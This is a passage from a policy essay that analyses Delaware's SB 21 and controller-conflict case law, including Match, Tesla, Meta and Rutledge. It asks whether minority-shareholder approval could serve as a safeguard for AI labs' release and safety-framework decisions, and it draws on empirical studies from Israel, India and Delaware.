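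The *Match* rule lasted less than a year. Delaware ended it in March 2025 by enacting Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which passed the state senate 20–0 and the house 32–7. Bell and colleagues count the law as one of several steps that protect Delaware's reputation with business amid "DExit", the worry that companies will move their legal home to another state.

SB 21 rewrote section 144 of the corporation statute. It first narrowed who counts as a controller. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, a shareholder is now a controller only by:

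- holding a majority of the votes for directors
- having the right to choose a majority of the board
- holding at least a third of the votes and running the business, if the two together give as much power as a majority would.

Mark Zuckerberg qualifies as a controller at Meta under the first test, and the OpenAI Foundation probably qualifies under the second. Before SB 21, the law set no minimum stake, and a court could treat someone with a fifth of the votes as a controller if that person had in fact dominated the company or a particular deal.

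The statute then made either approval enough for most deals. If one is properly obtained, a court can no longer award damages or block the deal over a breach of fiduciary duty. Going-private deals, in which minority shareholders lose their shares, still need both.

| What the controller obtained | Under *M&F Worldwide* and *Match* | Since SB 21, most deals | Since SB 21, going-private deals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
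| Neither approval | Controller must prove fairness | Deal must be fair | Deal must be fair |
| Committee only | Challenger must prove unfairness | Protected | Deal must be fair |
| Minority vote only | Challenger must prove unfairness | Protected | Deal must be fair |
| Both | Business judgment rule | Protected | Protected |

The committee route is also easier than it was. The board decides which directors are disinterested, even if most of the board is on the controller's side. The committee needs at least two members, and a majority of the truly disinterested ones can approve the deal, so one compromised member, such as McInerney, no longer invalidates the approval. A director of a listed company who meets the stock exchange's test of independence is strongly presumed to be disinterested, and a challenger can rebut that only with "substantial and particularized facts". Slovin, who left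 the M&F committee of his own accord, might well have that presumption today. The members must still act in good faith and without gross negligence.

A company that relies on a shareholder vote has to make the deal conditional on that vote by the time it puts the deal to the shareholders. This drops the *M&F Worldwide* requirement that the controller commit to the condition before bargaining starts. A controller can now agree the price with a friendly board, add the vote at the end, and get full protection if it passes, even though nobody independent has bargained for the shareholders.

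For most deals, then, a vote of the outside shareholders is optional, because a controller who has two acceptable directors doesn't need to ask the shareholders. But SB 21 didn't change a shareholder's right to ask a court to stop an action that broke the company's charter or bylaws, whoever approved it. If a lab's charter required a vote of the outside shareholders before a certain kind of release, a committee's approval wouldn't excuse the lab from holding that vote.

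### Counting the votes

SB 21 requires a majority of the votes *cast* by disinterested shareholders. The condition in the M&F letter was stricter, requiring a majority of *all* the shares that the controller did not own.

Suppose a company's outside shareholders hold 400 million votes. They cast 300 million of them on a deal with the controller, 160 million in favor and 140 million against. The controller's votes don't count under either rule.

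- Of the votes cast, 160 million out of 300 million is 53.3%, so the deal passes.
- Of all the disinterested votes, 160 million out of 400 million is 40%, so the deal fails.

Under the stricter rule, not voting has the same effect as voting no, whereas under SB 21, low turnout makes approval easier. If 300 million votes are cast, just over 150 million are enough, or 37.5% of all outside votes. If only 200 million are cast, just over 100 million are enough, or 25%. In general, if a fraction *t* of the outside votes is cast, the controller needs just over *t*/2 of all outside votes.

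Summaries of the law can obscure this distinction. *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors* (Ahmad, Bookout et al., 2026) describes the test as approval by a majority of the disinterested minority stockholders, which a reader could easily take for the stricter rule. A company that writes its own approval right can choose either rule, but it should specify which.

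### The challenge in Rutledge

Thomas Rutledge owned stock in Clearway Energy, a power company whose majority shareholder was Clearway Energy Group. In April 2024, Clearway Energy bought an interest in an Idaho wind project from that shareholder. A board committee approved a price of $107 million, but the deal closed at $117 million, and Rutledge said Clearway Energy had overpaid. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) noted that the board had found the committee members independent under stock exchange standards and that the shareholders never voted on the deal. Under *Match*, committee approval alone would have left the deal open to fairness review. Rutledge sued in May 2025, six weeks after SB 21 became law, and argued that the new rules violated Delaware's constitution.

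Rutledge first objected that the legislature had taken away part of the Court of Chancery's power. The state constitution guarantees that court the authority of the old English court of equity, which includes granting remedies for disloyalty. He relied on *DuPont v. DuPont* (1951), in which a husband claimed that a new law had moved his wife's suit for support from the Court of Chancery to a family court. The judges held that the legislature couldn't remove such a claim unless another court offered an adequate remedy.

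On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected the comparison. SB 21 sent no claims to another court. Rutledge could still bring his case in the Court of Chancery, which would decide whether the committee had met the conditions. The legislature had changed only the rules for judging the deal, and it had made similar changes before. For example, after a 1985 ruling held directors personally liable for gross negligence, the legislature let companies protect directors from paying damages for such mistakes. The court thought Rutledge's theory would put that law and several others in doubt.

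Rutledge also objected that the new rules applied to a deal that had closed nearly a year earlier. SB 21 covers past deals unless somebody had sued by February 17, 2025, and he said this destroyed a claim he owned. The court answered that he still had his claim and had lost something closer to an expectation that the law would stay the same, which the constitution doesn't protect. Even if he had lost a property right, the law needed only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim, and the court found one.

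Both answers are about the legislature's power. The judges presumed the statute was valid and required Rutledge to show otherwise. They didn't consider whether one device protects minority shareholders as well as two, and *M&F Worldwide* still contains the best argument that it doesn't.

### Approving a general plan

Shareholders often approve limits and leave the details to the board. In 2015 the shareholders of Investors Bancorp, a New Jersey bank holding company, approved a plan that let the directors award stock and options to employees, officers and themselves. The plan capped the total awards and set a separate cap on awards to outside directors. Within days the board began deciding its own members' awards, which came to about $51.5 million. The outside directors received an average of more than $2 million each, far more than directors of similar banks.

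In *In re Investors Bancorp* (2017), the directors argued that the shareholders had already approved the awards, since each was below the caps. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. If shareholders approve specific awards, or a formula that leaves the directors no discretion, they have ratified the awards. If they approve only caps, the directors must still use their discretion properly, and a shareholder who plausibly claims that they didn't can make them prove that the awards were fair.

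The ruling concerned directors' pay, so it doesn't govern every later decision made under a general approval. But it shows that a shareholder vote loses its value when the voters don't know what they are approving. A board that wants the protection of a vote has to ask shareholders to approve the decision itself.

### Tesla and voting after the fact

Tesla's repeated shareholder votes on Elon Musk's pay have tested what such a vote can do. In March 2018, shareholders approved stock options worth up to about $56 billion if the company met certain targets. Musk held about 22% of the votes at the time. Excluding his and his brother's shares, about 73% of the votes cast were in favor.

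In January 2024, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Court of Chancery canceled Musk's grant in *Tornetta v. Musk*. She found that Musk had controlled the negotiations, largely through his ties to the directors who were meant to bargain with him. Shareholders had approved the grant, but the voting documents had called those directors independent and left out how the process went, so Tesla had to prove that the grant was fair, and it failed to do so.

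Tesla then asked its shareholders to approve the same grant again. In June 2024, about 72% of the votes cast were in favor, again without the Musk brothers' shares. The voters had the court's own account of what went wrong, so it is hard to say that they lacked information about the original process. In December, McCormick still refused to change her ruling. She held that a company can't reverse a judgment by creating new evidence after the trial, that Tesla had raised the argument too late, that a vote alone can't cleanse a deal with a controller, and that the new voting documents misstated what the vote could achieve.

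Shareholders also faced a different choice in the second vote. In 2018 a refusal would have sent the board back to negotiate. By 2024 Musk had met every target, and he had said in public that he would rather build AI and robotics products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of the votes. Shareholders may have approved the grant because they thought it was fair payment for work already done or because they feared what he would do if they refused, and the vote count doesn't show how many had each reason.

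The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's options in December 2025 because canceling the whole grant was the wrong remedy, since it left him unpaid for six years of work. Its decision therefore didn't depend on whether shareholders can ratify a controller's deal after a court has struck it down.

SB 21 would have treated the grant differently, because Musk's 22% of the votes was below the one-third minimum for counting as a controller. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that for conflicted deals with ordinary directors and officers, the statute allows an informed and uncoerced vote to ratify what the company has already done, as long as nobody had sued by the February cutoff. The firm reads the statute as ruling out later ratification of a controller's deals. The wording is less clear, because the part on controllers does mention ratification, but only for deals whose terms make them depend on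 the vote. A deal that took effect years ago without such a term can hardly qualify.

Tesla had meanwhile moved its legal home to Texas. In November 2025 its shareholders approved a new award for Musk, worth up to about $1 trillion, with more than 75% of the votes in favor. That percentage was higher than in 2018 or 2024, but it is a weaker measure of what the other shareholders wanted because, unlike the earlier figures, it included Musk's own shares, about 15% of the total.

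### Meta and the controller's own votes

Shareholder approval means little when the controller has enough votes to grant it alone, as Zuckerberg did for Meta's 2016 share reclassification. The company proposed to give shareholders two new nonvoting shares for every share they held. Everyone would get the same shares, but they were worth more to Zuckerberg because he could sell or give them away and keep control.

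The plan changed the charter, so it needed a shareholder vote, but the company did not ask for separate approval by a majority of the outside shareholders. The plan would have passed even if all of them had voted no.

The board had also set up a committee of three directors to negotiate with Zuckerberg. Documents from the later lawsuit showed that one of them, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, had texted Zuckerberg advice during the talks on how to make his case. The company dropped the plan in September 2017, a few days before the trial. The shareholders' best protection was the prospect of Zuckerberg having to defend the process in court under the fairness standard.

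That protection is weaker now. If a company proposed the same plan today, a court would probably treat it as a controller's deal, since it would make the controller's position more secure, a benefit the other shareholders don't share. Under *Match*, Andreessen's messages might have disqualified the whole committee, but under SB 21 the approval of the other two of its three members could protect the plan without any vote by the outside shareholders, provided those two were disinterested, informed and careful enough.

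## Whether the ratification model carries over to safety decisions

Delaware's practice of asking the other shareholders about a controller's conflicted deals suggests an argument for asking them about safety as well. It runs as follows:

1. A controller can gain from a decision whose risks fall on other people.
2. Where interests diverge in this way, the consent of someone independent is a better safeguard than the controller's word.
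3. Outside shareholders can give informed, uncoerced consent.
4. So safety decisions should need their consent.

The argument applies well when a founder sells the company an overpriced data center. It applies less well to the release of a dangerous model, mainly because the people who would vote are not the people most at risk, and because the law gives the controller no reason to hold a vote.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

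Suppose a lab expects a new model to add $10 billion to its value, but there is a 1% chance that somebody will use the model in a cyberattack that does $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion. The lab could pay the victims at most $100 billion, which is everything it has, so its own expected cost is $1 billion. The release is worth $9 billion to the shareholders and costs everyone else $19 billion. A founder with 10% of the equity gains $900 million, and the outside shareholders gain the other $8.1 billion.

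In a safety decision, the controller profits from a risk to others, but so does every other shareholder. In the data-center sale, by contrast, the founder gained at the other shareholders' expense, so they had a good reason to vote no.

Delaware law distinguishes decisions that benefit all shareholders equally from those that benefit only the controller. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) illustrates this distinction with *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971). Sinclair Oil made a Venezuelan subsidiary pay out nearly all its profits as dividends, which left the subsidiary unable to expand elsewhere. Although Sinclair wanted the cash for its own projects, every share received the same dividend, so the Delaware Supreme Court treated the payout as an ordinary business decision. Sinclair had also excused itself from a contractual obligation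 to the subsidiary, and the court called that self-dealing because the other shareholders got nothing comparable. A model release resembles the dividend, but it would become self-dealing if the lab licensed the model on unusually cheap terms to another company the founder owned.

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that most of Meta's shareholders hold diversified portfolios, so they lose money when Meta profits by harming the rest of the economy. Institutions held about 75% of Meta's publicly traded stock, while Mark Zuckerberg had some $67.6 billion in this one company. McRitchie argued that this difference created a conflict of interest, and he wanted Zuckerberg and the directors to prove that Meta's whole business model was fair. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular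 company, so a large stake in it creates no conflict with those shareholders.

The CLS Blue Sky Blog essay accepts the result but argues that Laster went too far in denying the conflict. Controllers often have interests of their own, and the law tolerates them as long as the money is split evenly. A board may also choose to avoid harming the wider economy, but shareholders can't force it to.

McRitchie's economic argument is still relevant to how shareholders would vote. If $12 billion of the $19 billion expected loss in the example fell on other listed companies, a fund that owns 1% of every company would gain $90 million from the release and lose $120 million on its other holdings. It should therefore vote no, even though the founder would vote yes. Some outside shareholders would be more cautious than the controller for this reason, but only about harm that reduces share prices, so injuries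 and deaths would barely count in the fund's calculation.

### The missing legal incentive

Controllers usually put conflicted deals to the other shareholders because proper approval protects the deal in court, under *M&F Worldwide* and now section 144. The business judgment rule normally protects a model release already, and a vote can't add to that protection. The lab's lawyers would expect a vote to cause delay and require a lot of disclosure, and the lab might lose it.

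This is the main difference between safety decisions and conflicted deals, though some of those deals have had the same problem. *The Controlling Shareholder Enforcement Gap* (Fiegenbaum 2019) found that shareholders rarely sued over controllers' deals other than buyouts of the minority. Without a real threat of a lawsuit, Fiegenbaum wrote, the people planning a deal had "nothing to gain" from seeking approval from both a committee and the minority. If the threat was too weak to make companies seek approval for plain self-dealing, a lab that faces no such threat is unlikely to seek it for a release.

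A legislature should not try to recreate the incentive by reducing a lab's liability for any release its shareholders had approved. Shareholders who approve an overpriced deal give up their own claim to compensation, but they should not be able to give up the claims of others, such as a hospital whose computers someone later disables with the model's help.

### What could replace the incentive

A stock exchange could make the vote compulsory. *Conflicts of Interest in Publicly-Traded and Closely-Held Corporations* (Goshen, 2005) found that Canada and the United Kingdom required disinterested shareholders to approve certain conflicted deals at listed companies. Israel required the support of at least a third of them. An exchange could treat changes to a safety framework in the same way. But exchanges compete for listings, and Britain's regulator dropped the requirement for a shareholder vote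 on such deals in 2024 to attract listings to London. Nasdaq already excuses controlled companies from some of its rules and would have little reason to impose a new one on the largest listings it has ever had.

Investors could also demand an approval right in return for their money. Similarly, Laster suggested in the Meta case that founders who put broader duties in the charter might raise capital more cheaply from investors who valued those duties. But *AI Governance*, by the investment fund Variant, reports that stronger controls make a startup harder to finance, while a clause requiring a heightened vote to change the mission costs it almost nothing. Of 19 public benefit corporations trading in the United States, only four required a heightened vote to weaken their stated mission.

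Investors have the most influence when a company needs their money. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, before its public offering, according to thezvi. Goshen argues more generally that a company that can finance itself from profits escapes much of the discipline investors could impose.

Regulation could require independent approval, which would make the controller's incentives matter less, but the penalty would still have to be large enough to deter violations. Illinois passed a law on advanced AI in 2026 with maximum penalties, according to Carahsoft, of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $3 million about every 24 minutes. A court order blocking a release would worry a lab much more than such a fine.

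Reputation is the remaining constraint on a controller. Goshen thinks a controller who expects to deal with the same investors again will treat them decently even where no court would intervene. But investors in an AI lab may well admire a founder who releases models quickly. Employees, customers and governments are more likely to punish recklessness, but they can only react to what they see. They would notice a weaker safety framework sooner than the internal use of an untested model by staff.

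### Directors' duty of oversight

If no vote takes place, the directors' own duties are the main internal safeguard. The *Caremark* duty, named after a 1996 Delaware decision, seems to suit the case of a dangerous model well. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to legal violations and other central risks, and they must not ignore clear warnings, or red flags, in bad faith.

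The Court of Chancery's August 2026 decision about Boeing shows how little this requires. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing hundreds of people. In January 2024 a panel blew off another Boeing plane in midair because workers had removed the panel's four bolts and not put them back. Yim, Cohen and Weiden report in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that federal regulators then listed 97 alleged violations. Shareholders sued and made 95 pages of allegations about warnings the board had received over the years.

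Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the case. Boeing's board had a committee of independent safety experts and discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. She reasoned that regular reports of problems may only show that the reporting system works, and that choosing how to respond to them is a business judgment. "If everything is a red flag, then nothing is," she wrote. Wachtell Lipton (2026) adds that even gross negligence isn't enough for liability, because directors must know they are failing in their duties.

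A lab's board could satisfy this standard and still approve a very dangerous release. Suppose the directors read a test report that the model can guide an amateur through a cyberattack, discuss it for an hour, and decide that the existing safeguards are enough. A court would probably defer to them even if their reasoning was poor, because they had a reporting system and used it. As of May 2026, however, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

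The duty is stronger where directors knowingly let the company break the law. In a 2025 case about Regions Bank, which Yim and colleagues contrast with Boeing, Chancellor McCormick let a claim proceed because the board had allegedly put off ending illegal practices for a year and a half while it planned how to replace the revenue. Safety legislation therefore also strengthens the directors' duty, because a board that knowingly left a violation in place would look more like the one at Regions Bank. At the end of the Meta case, Laster likewise called corporate law the wrong tool for preventing harm to outsiders but noted that it does punish directors who deliberately break other laws.

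Even a strong oversight claim comes after the harm. Shareholders bring it on the company's behalf, usually to recover the company's losses, and such claims rarely reach trial. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, and CLS Blue Sky Blog describes it as perhaps the first oversight claim against a public company's director to do so.

A lab's status as a public benefit corporation does not help much either. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that courts defer to directors on how they balance profit against the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and at a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, according to Variant. Shareholders who are making money from a risky strategy are unlikely to sue to stop it.

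### Consent before the harm or compensation afterwards

The case for independent consent is strongest where money can't compensate for the harm. Goshen explains the choice between consent and fairness review with a distinction from property law. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants something must get the owner's consent. Under a *liability rule*, they can take it without consent if they pay a fair price, which a court can set. A majority-of-the-minority vote is a property rule because the deal can't happen unless the outside shareholders agree, while fairness review is a liability rule because the controller can push the deal through and defend the price later.

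In his example, an asset is worth $100 to the minority and $200 to the controller. Under fairness review, the controller can take it for $101, because any price between the two valuations is fair. If the minority can refuse, it may get $199. But it may also demand $201 when the controller has offered $180, and lose a deal that would have benefited both sides. Requiring consent therefore stops more bad deals than fairness review does, but also more good ones.

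The liability rule fails for a catastrophe. In the example of the $2 trillion cyberattack, the lab could pay only 5% of the damage, and no payment would bring back anyone who died. Courts also have trouble valuing even ordinary deals. *Fixing MFW* (Goshen, Hamdani and Lund, 2025) therefore proposes letting them avoid the task when the interested parties have endorsed a deal and its price. A judge would have to guess the dollar value of a 1% chance of a national blackout.

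Somebody should therefore have the power to refuse beforehand, but it doesn't follow that shareholders should have it. A property rule protects whoever holds the right to refuse, and a dangerous release puts other people's safety at risk. If a factory's minority owners were asked whether it may pollute a river, they might refuse, but their approval would not mean that the people downstream had consented.

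Shareholders with a veto might approve a dangerous release in exchange for money. If the release is worth $9 billion to the company, they could hold out for a special dividend. This kind of bargaining gets minority shareholders a better price in a conflicted deal, but it would not make the release any less dangerous.

Outside shareholders, however, don't share all the controller's motives. They take less personal pride in being first, and they would lose money if a reckless release ruined the company. Requiring their consent would filter out releases that are bad for both the lab and the public, some of which a very ambitious founder with a small stake might approve.

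Shareholder votes are also easier to justify when letting a harmful release through is worse than delaying a harmless one. Suppose that 10 of every 100 flagged releases would do serious harm, and that a vote would stop eight of them while wrongly delaying nine of the 90 harmless ones. Preventing eight seriously harmful releases would usually matter more than avoiding nine delays, so the vote would usually be worth holding. If shareholders approved whatever management recommended, the vote would prevent no harm and only take up time. The case for a vote therefore depends on whether shareholders can tell harmful releases from harmless ones.

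### Whether outside shareholders can know enough

Goshen warns that studying a proposal takes time, so many shareholders either don't vote or blindly follow management. He puts his hope in sophisticated investors who can judge a deal for themselves. A pension fund's analysts can judge the price of a data center, but few could tell whether a model's safeguards would hold up against a determined attacker.

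The evidence may also be too sensitive to send to shareholders. A full account of how a model helped testers break into a power company's network would help anyone planning a similar attack. Test results can also move the share price, and federal disclosure rules generally stop a listed company from giving such news to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it secret. A vote of all shareholders would in practice require the company to make the evidence public.

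Delaware lawyers take the quality of information seriously, and Licht (2020) considers whether the law is moving towards accepting only fully informed consent as a cure for a conflicted deal. By that standard, shareholders who had read only management's own summary of the danger could hardly give valid approval to a release. They would need someone independent to check the facts, and three recent arrangements might provide such a person.

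Evaluators who work inside the lab would be the fastest, because they could see worrying results the same day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies in September 2026. Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to them. thezvi interprets Anthropic's listing documents to mean that it will host the evaluators whatever its rivals do. Whether shareholders learned about worrying results would depend on whom the evaluators' contract allowed them to tell.

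Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026 that provides for an external auditor. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes the accord as also covering internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company would face no legal penalty for ignoring its auditor's findings. An audit of internal controls also covers less than shareholders would need to know, because a lab can follow all its own procedures and still release a dangerous model.

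Illinois's law is firmer. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models, explain each departure from the law and recommend improvements. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

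The law also protects the auditor's independence and access fairly well. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, although Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer can impose confidentiality rules. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor and developer may have no financial ties apart from the audit fee, which can't depend on the result.

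Shareholders would see much less than the auditor does. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report. A yearly audit could support a yearly vote on the safety framework, but it would usually come too early or too late for a particular release. Illinois does require a report before each new or substantially changed model is released, including a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), but the company writes that report itself.

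An evaluator could give shareholders a verdict, such as "the model crossed the danger threshold and the safeguards failed", without publishing the method. That would solve the secrecy problem, though the verdict would still move the share price. The evaluator would also be the one measuring the risk, leaving shareholders to decide only whether to accept it.

In *Controlling the corporate controllers' misbehaviour*, Pacces proposes that outside shareholders choose a minority of the directors to vet self-dealing, which is similar to Bebchuk and Hamdani's proposal. Because there would be few of them, these directors could read confidential test results and meet the same afternoon. But a lab that also gave them safety decisions would have to decide whose interests they should protect.

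### Whether a falling share price is coercion

Shareholders who reject a profitable release can expect their shares to fall. Delaware law would not treat that as coercion, since a vote cast for profit still counts as free. This is troubling for safety decisions, because shareholders can freely vote to put money ahead of other people's lives.

*Amoral Drift* gives another reason to expect this, drawn from work by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Shareholders act on their consciences to the extent that they feel responsible for the outcome. Someone with a millionth of the votes feels hardly responsible, and may back a harmful plan they would reject if the choice were theirs alone.

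The controller can still add the kind of pressure that courts do object to. Before a vote on a release, a lab's founder could threaten to build the next model elsewhere, much as Elon Musk did at Tesla. A company could also sign contracts that it can't afford without the new model's revenue, and ask the shareholders to approve the release only afterwards, when a refusal might mean default. To leave shareholders free to refuse, the lab would have to hold the vote before it signed the contracts.

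Some investors would also have their own reasons to approve. thezvi reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, and both companies own Anthropic stock. A supplier of computing power gains from more models as well as from a higher share price, so it would not count as disinterested. Google and Amazon hold nonvoting shares, which reduces the problem at Anthropic.

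### A compute deal, a weaker framework and an urgent release

Suppose first that a lab's founder owns another company that rents out computing power. The lab agrees to pay it $20 billion for capacity that would cost $18 billion elsewhere. This is plain self-dealing, and the ratification model fits it well. The outside shareholders would bear most of the $2 billion overcharge, they can compare prices, they have weeks to decide, and their approval gives the founder protection in court.

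But the shareholders' vote protects their money. If the founder cuts the price to $18 billion, they have good reason to approve, and the lab still owes $18 billion even if it later wants to pause training. The reasoning in *Investors Bancorp* suggests that shareholders who approve a computing contract haven't approved everything the lab does with the computers. A vote could improve safety if the shareholders insisted on a right to suspend payments during a safety pause, but the conflict over price gives them no reason to ask for one.

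The ratification model is harder to apply to a weakened safety framework. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The usual defense is that a careful developer that stops alone lets less careful ones overtake it. The obvious objection is that a promise to stop matters most when keeping it would put the developer at a disadvantage.

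Shareholders could have voted on the rewrite, since it contained no dangerous secrets and the company could have waited a month or two. But the company lacked the legal incentive to hold a vote, because the rewrite was not self-dealing. Investors also had a financial reason to approve it, since a pause would have cost them money. A vote would have made management defend the rewrite to people it didn't employ, though they might not have objected.

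The wording of the question would have mattered a great deal. The new policy also introduced safety roadmaps and risk reports, which a cautious investor might have welcomed. A single vote on the whole document would have tied these measures to parts the investor might have opposed, as in the Charter Communications case. A fair vote would have asked investors about the pause pledge separately.

An approval right would also have to cover exceptions already written into a framework. Variant quotes a clause in which OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If the right covered only amendments, OpenAI could argue that using this clause didn't amend the policy and so didn't need approval.

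In the last case, a rival has just launched a powerful model, and the lab wants to release its own within four days. That is too little time for a shareholder vote. The lab's model has crossed the danger threshold, and the safety team is unsure about the safeguards. But delay isn't always the safe choice, since the lab's model might help hospitals and power companies fix weaknesses that the rival's model has made easier to exploit.

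Shareholders could have helped only by approving a rule for such cases in advance. A rule that let the board release flagged models "where appropriate" would be as uninformative as the pay caps in *Investors Bancorp*. A more useful rule would bar any release above a stated threshold until a named evaluator had confirmed that specific safeguards worked, with a narrow exception for supplying defenders first. The evaluator would apply the rule within the four days, and the release would be delayed if it couldn't finish in time.

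## What minority votes achieve, and how outside shareholders vote on safety

Outside shareholders with a binding vote can restrain a controller, at least when the controller is taking their money. Studies from Israel and India support this fairly well, and American research adds weaker evidence. Whether shareholders would use such a vote to make AI safer is much less certain. The best evidence comes from advisory votes at Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, where most outside shareholders have opposed proposals about AI.

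### Israel's vote on controllers' pay

Most listed companies in Israel have a controller, who often runs the company or employs relatives in senior jobs. A high salary is an easy way for the controller to take money out of the company. Until 2011, pay for controllers and their relatives needed the support of only a third of the outside shareholders, and the approval lasted indefinitely. A reform that year raised the threshold to a majority and required a new vote every three years. Without approval by the deadline, an executive could receive no more than a low amount set by law.

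Fried, Kamar and Yafeh (2019), in *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling*, collected data on about 4,900 executives at 554 companies on the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange from 2008 to 2015. ("Tunneling" is a controller's extraction of money from a company.) They compared changes in the pay of controllers and their relatives with changes in the pay of the companies' other executives, which did not need the new approval. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out influences that affect both groups equally, such as a recession or a general rise in wages.

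Controllers and their relatives earned 13% to 17% less than they would have without the reform. Their median pay stayed at about one million shekels, so much of the effect probably came from raises they didn't get, but some took large cuts. Of the 773 approvals under the new rule, 280 (36%) came with a pay cut, about twice the rate for other approvals. Rami Levy, who controlled and ran a supermarket chain, halved his bonus to win the vote, which cut his total pay by 26%.

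After the reform, some controllers and their relatives gave up their executive pay or their jobs. The share who dropped off their company's list of best-paid executives each year rose from about 6% to between 9% and 12%, while the rate for other executives did not rise. About 50 stayed in their jobs for little or no pay, and executives with no tie to the controller replaced about 30 others.

The three-year deadline makes these results unusually persuasive, because a controller couldn't avoid the vote by leaving an existing salary unchanged. But Fried and colleagues did not find that the votes had the most effect where pay was high for the company's size and performance, so it is unclear how well shareholders identified who was overpaid. They also found no clear rise in company value. Among 108 companies with data, other deals with controllers and their associates fell by about half relative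 to assets. This suggests that controllers didn't take the money another way, though Fried and colleagues wanted more data before concluding this.

### Deals with the controller in India

India's rule covers a wider range of dealings. A 2013 law and a similar rule from the securities regulator required listed companies to get shareholders' approval for large related-party transactions, such as a purchase from another company the controller owns. Shareholders connected to the other party could not vote. *Majority-of-Minority Shareholder Voting Rights Can Reduce Expropriation* (Li 2022) examined 348 of these resolutions from the first two years. More than a quarter of the eligible votes went against 34 of them (9.77%), compared with 0.56% of other resolutions at the same companies.

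The rule also seems to have discouraged deals before they reached a vote. Li found that companies more likely to be affected by the rule cut their related-party transactions relative to less exposed companies. The link between these transactions and profitability also became stronger at the more exposed companies, which would be expected if the rule had mainly removed bad deals. Share prices rose on news that the rule was likely to pass, and foreign institutions increased their holdings after it took effect.

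Li's comparison is weaker than the Israeli one because companies more exposed to the rule may differ from the rest in other ways. The rise in share prices shows only that investors expected the rule to help. The voting figures cover only the deals that controllers still thought worth putting to their shareholders.

### Buyouts in Delaware

American research on minority votes mostly concerns buyouts in which a controller buys out the minority shareholders. Delaware law doesn't require a minority vote on these buyouts, so researchers have studied what happened when judges changed the incentive to hold one.

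A controller can buy out the minority through a merger, which the board negotiates, or through a tender offer made directly to the shareholders. In the *Siliconix* case of 2001, Delaware's Court of Chancery largely exempted tender offers from fairness review. Four years later, in *Cox Communications*, a judge suggested treating both forms alike, so that a controller would escape fairness review only if both an independent committee and the minority approved. In *The Effect of Delaware Doctrine on Freezeout Structure & Outcomes*, Restrepo and Subramanian (2015) compared 79 buyouts announced between those two rulings with 66 announced between *Cox* and the first M&F Worldwide ruling in 2013.

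Restrepo and Subramanian measured how far the target company's shares outperformed the market from 30 trading days before the announcement to the day after it. Before *Cox*, the average gain was about 41% in mergers and 18% in tender offers. After *Cox*, it was about 20% in mergers and 22% in tender offers. They conclude that narrowing the legal gap between the two deal types also narrowed the gap in what shareholders received.

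But most of that convergence came from mergers, where the average gain halved. This is good news for minority shareholders only if gains in tender offers would otherwise have fallen just as far, which the method assumes. The study acknowledges that it can't rule out selection bias, since controllers chose which kind of deal to make. It also can't isolate the effect of the vote, because nearly every buyout in the sample had a committee negotiating for the minority as well.

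The American studies are more convincing about when controllers offer a vote. The share of merger buyouts that depended on a minority vote rose from 33% before *Cox* to 50% after it. *Judicial Deference, Procedural Protections, and Deal Outcomes in Freezeout Transactions* (2018) found another significant rise after the *M&F Worldwide* decision made court review more lenient for controllers who used both an independent committee and a minority vote.

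The trend later reversed. Restrepo and Subramanian (2026), in *Declining MOM Conditions in Freezeout Transactions and the MOOM Alternative*, report that the share of buyouts with minority-vote conditions fell from about 80% to about 45% after three rulings in 2022 and 2023 unintentionally made the conditions less attractive. They expect the share to recover under SB 21. The drop is further evidence that a lab would not voluntarily hold a safety vote without a legal reward for doing so.

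Restrepo and Subramanian also discuss hold-up, in which an activist investor threatens to defeat a deal unless the controller pays more. They propose requiring a majority of the "original minority", which would presumably stop investors from buying shares after the announcement to block the deal. A lab would need a similar protection, since an investor could buy shares to delay a valuable release and then ask to be paid to stop.

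### Deals that nobody proposes

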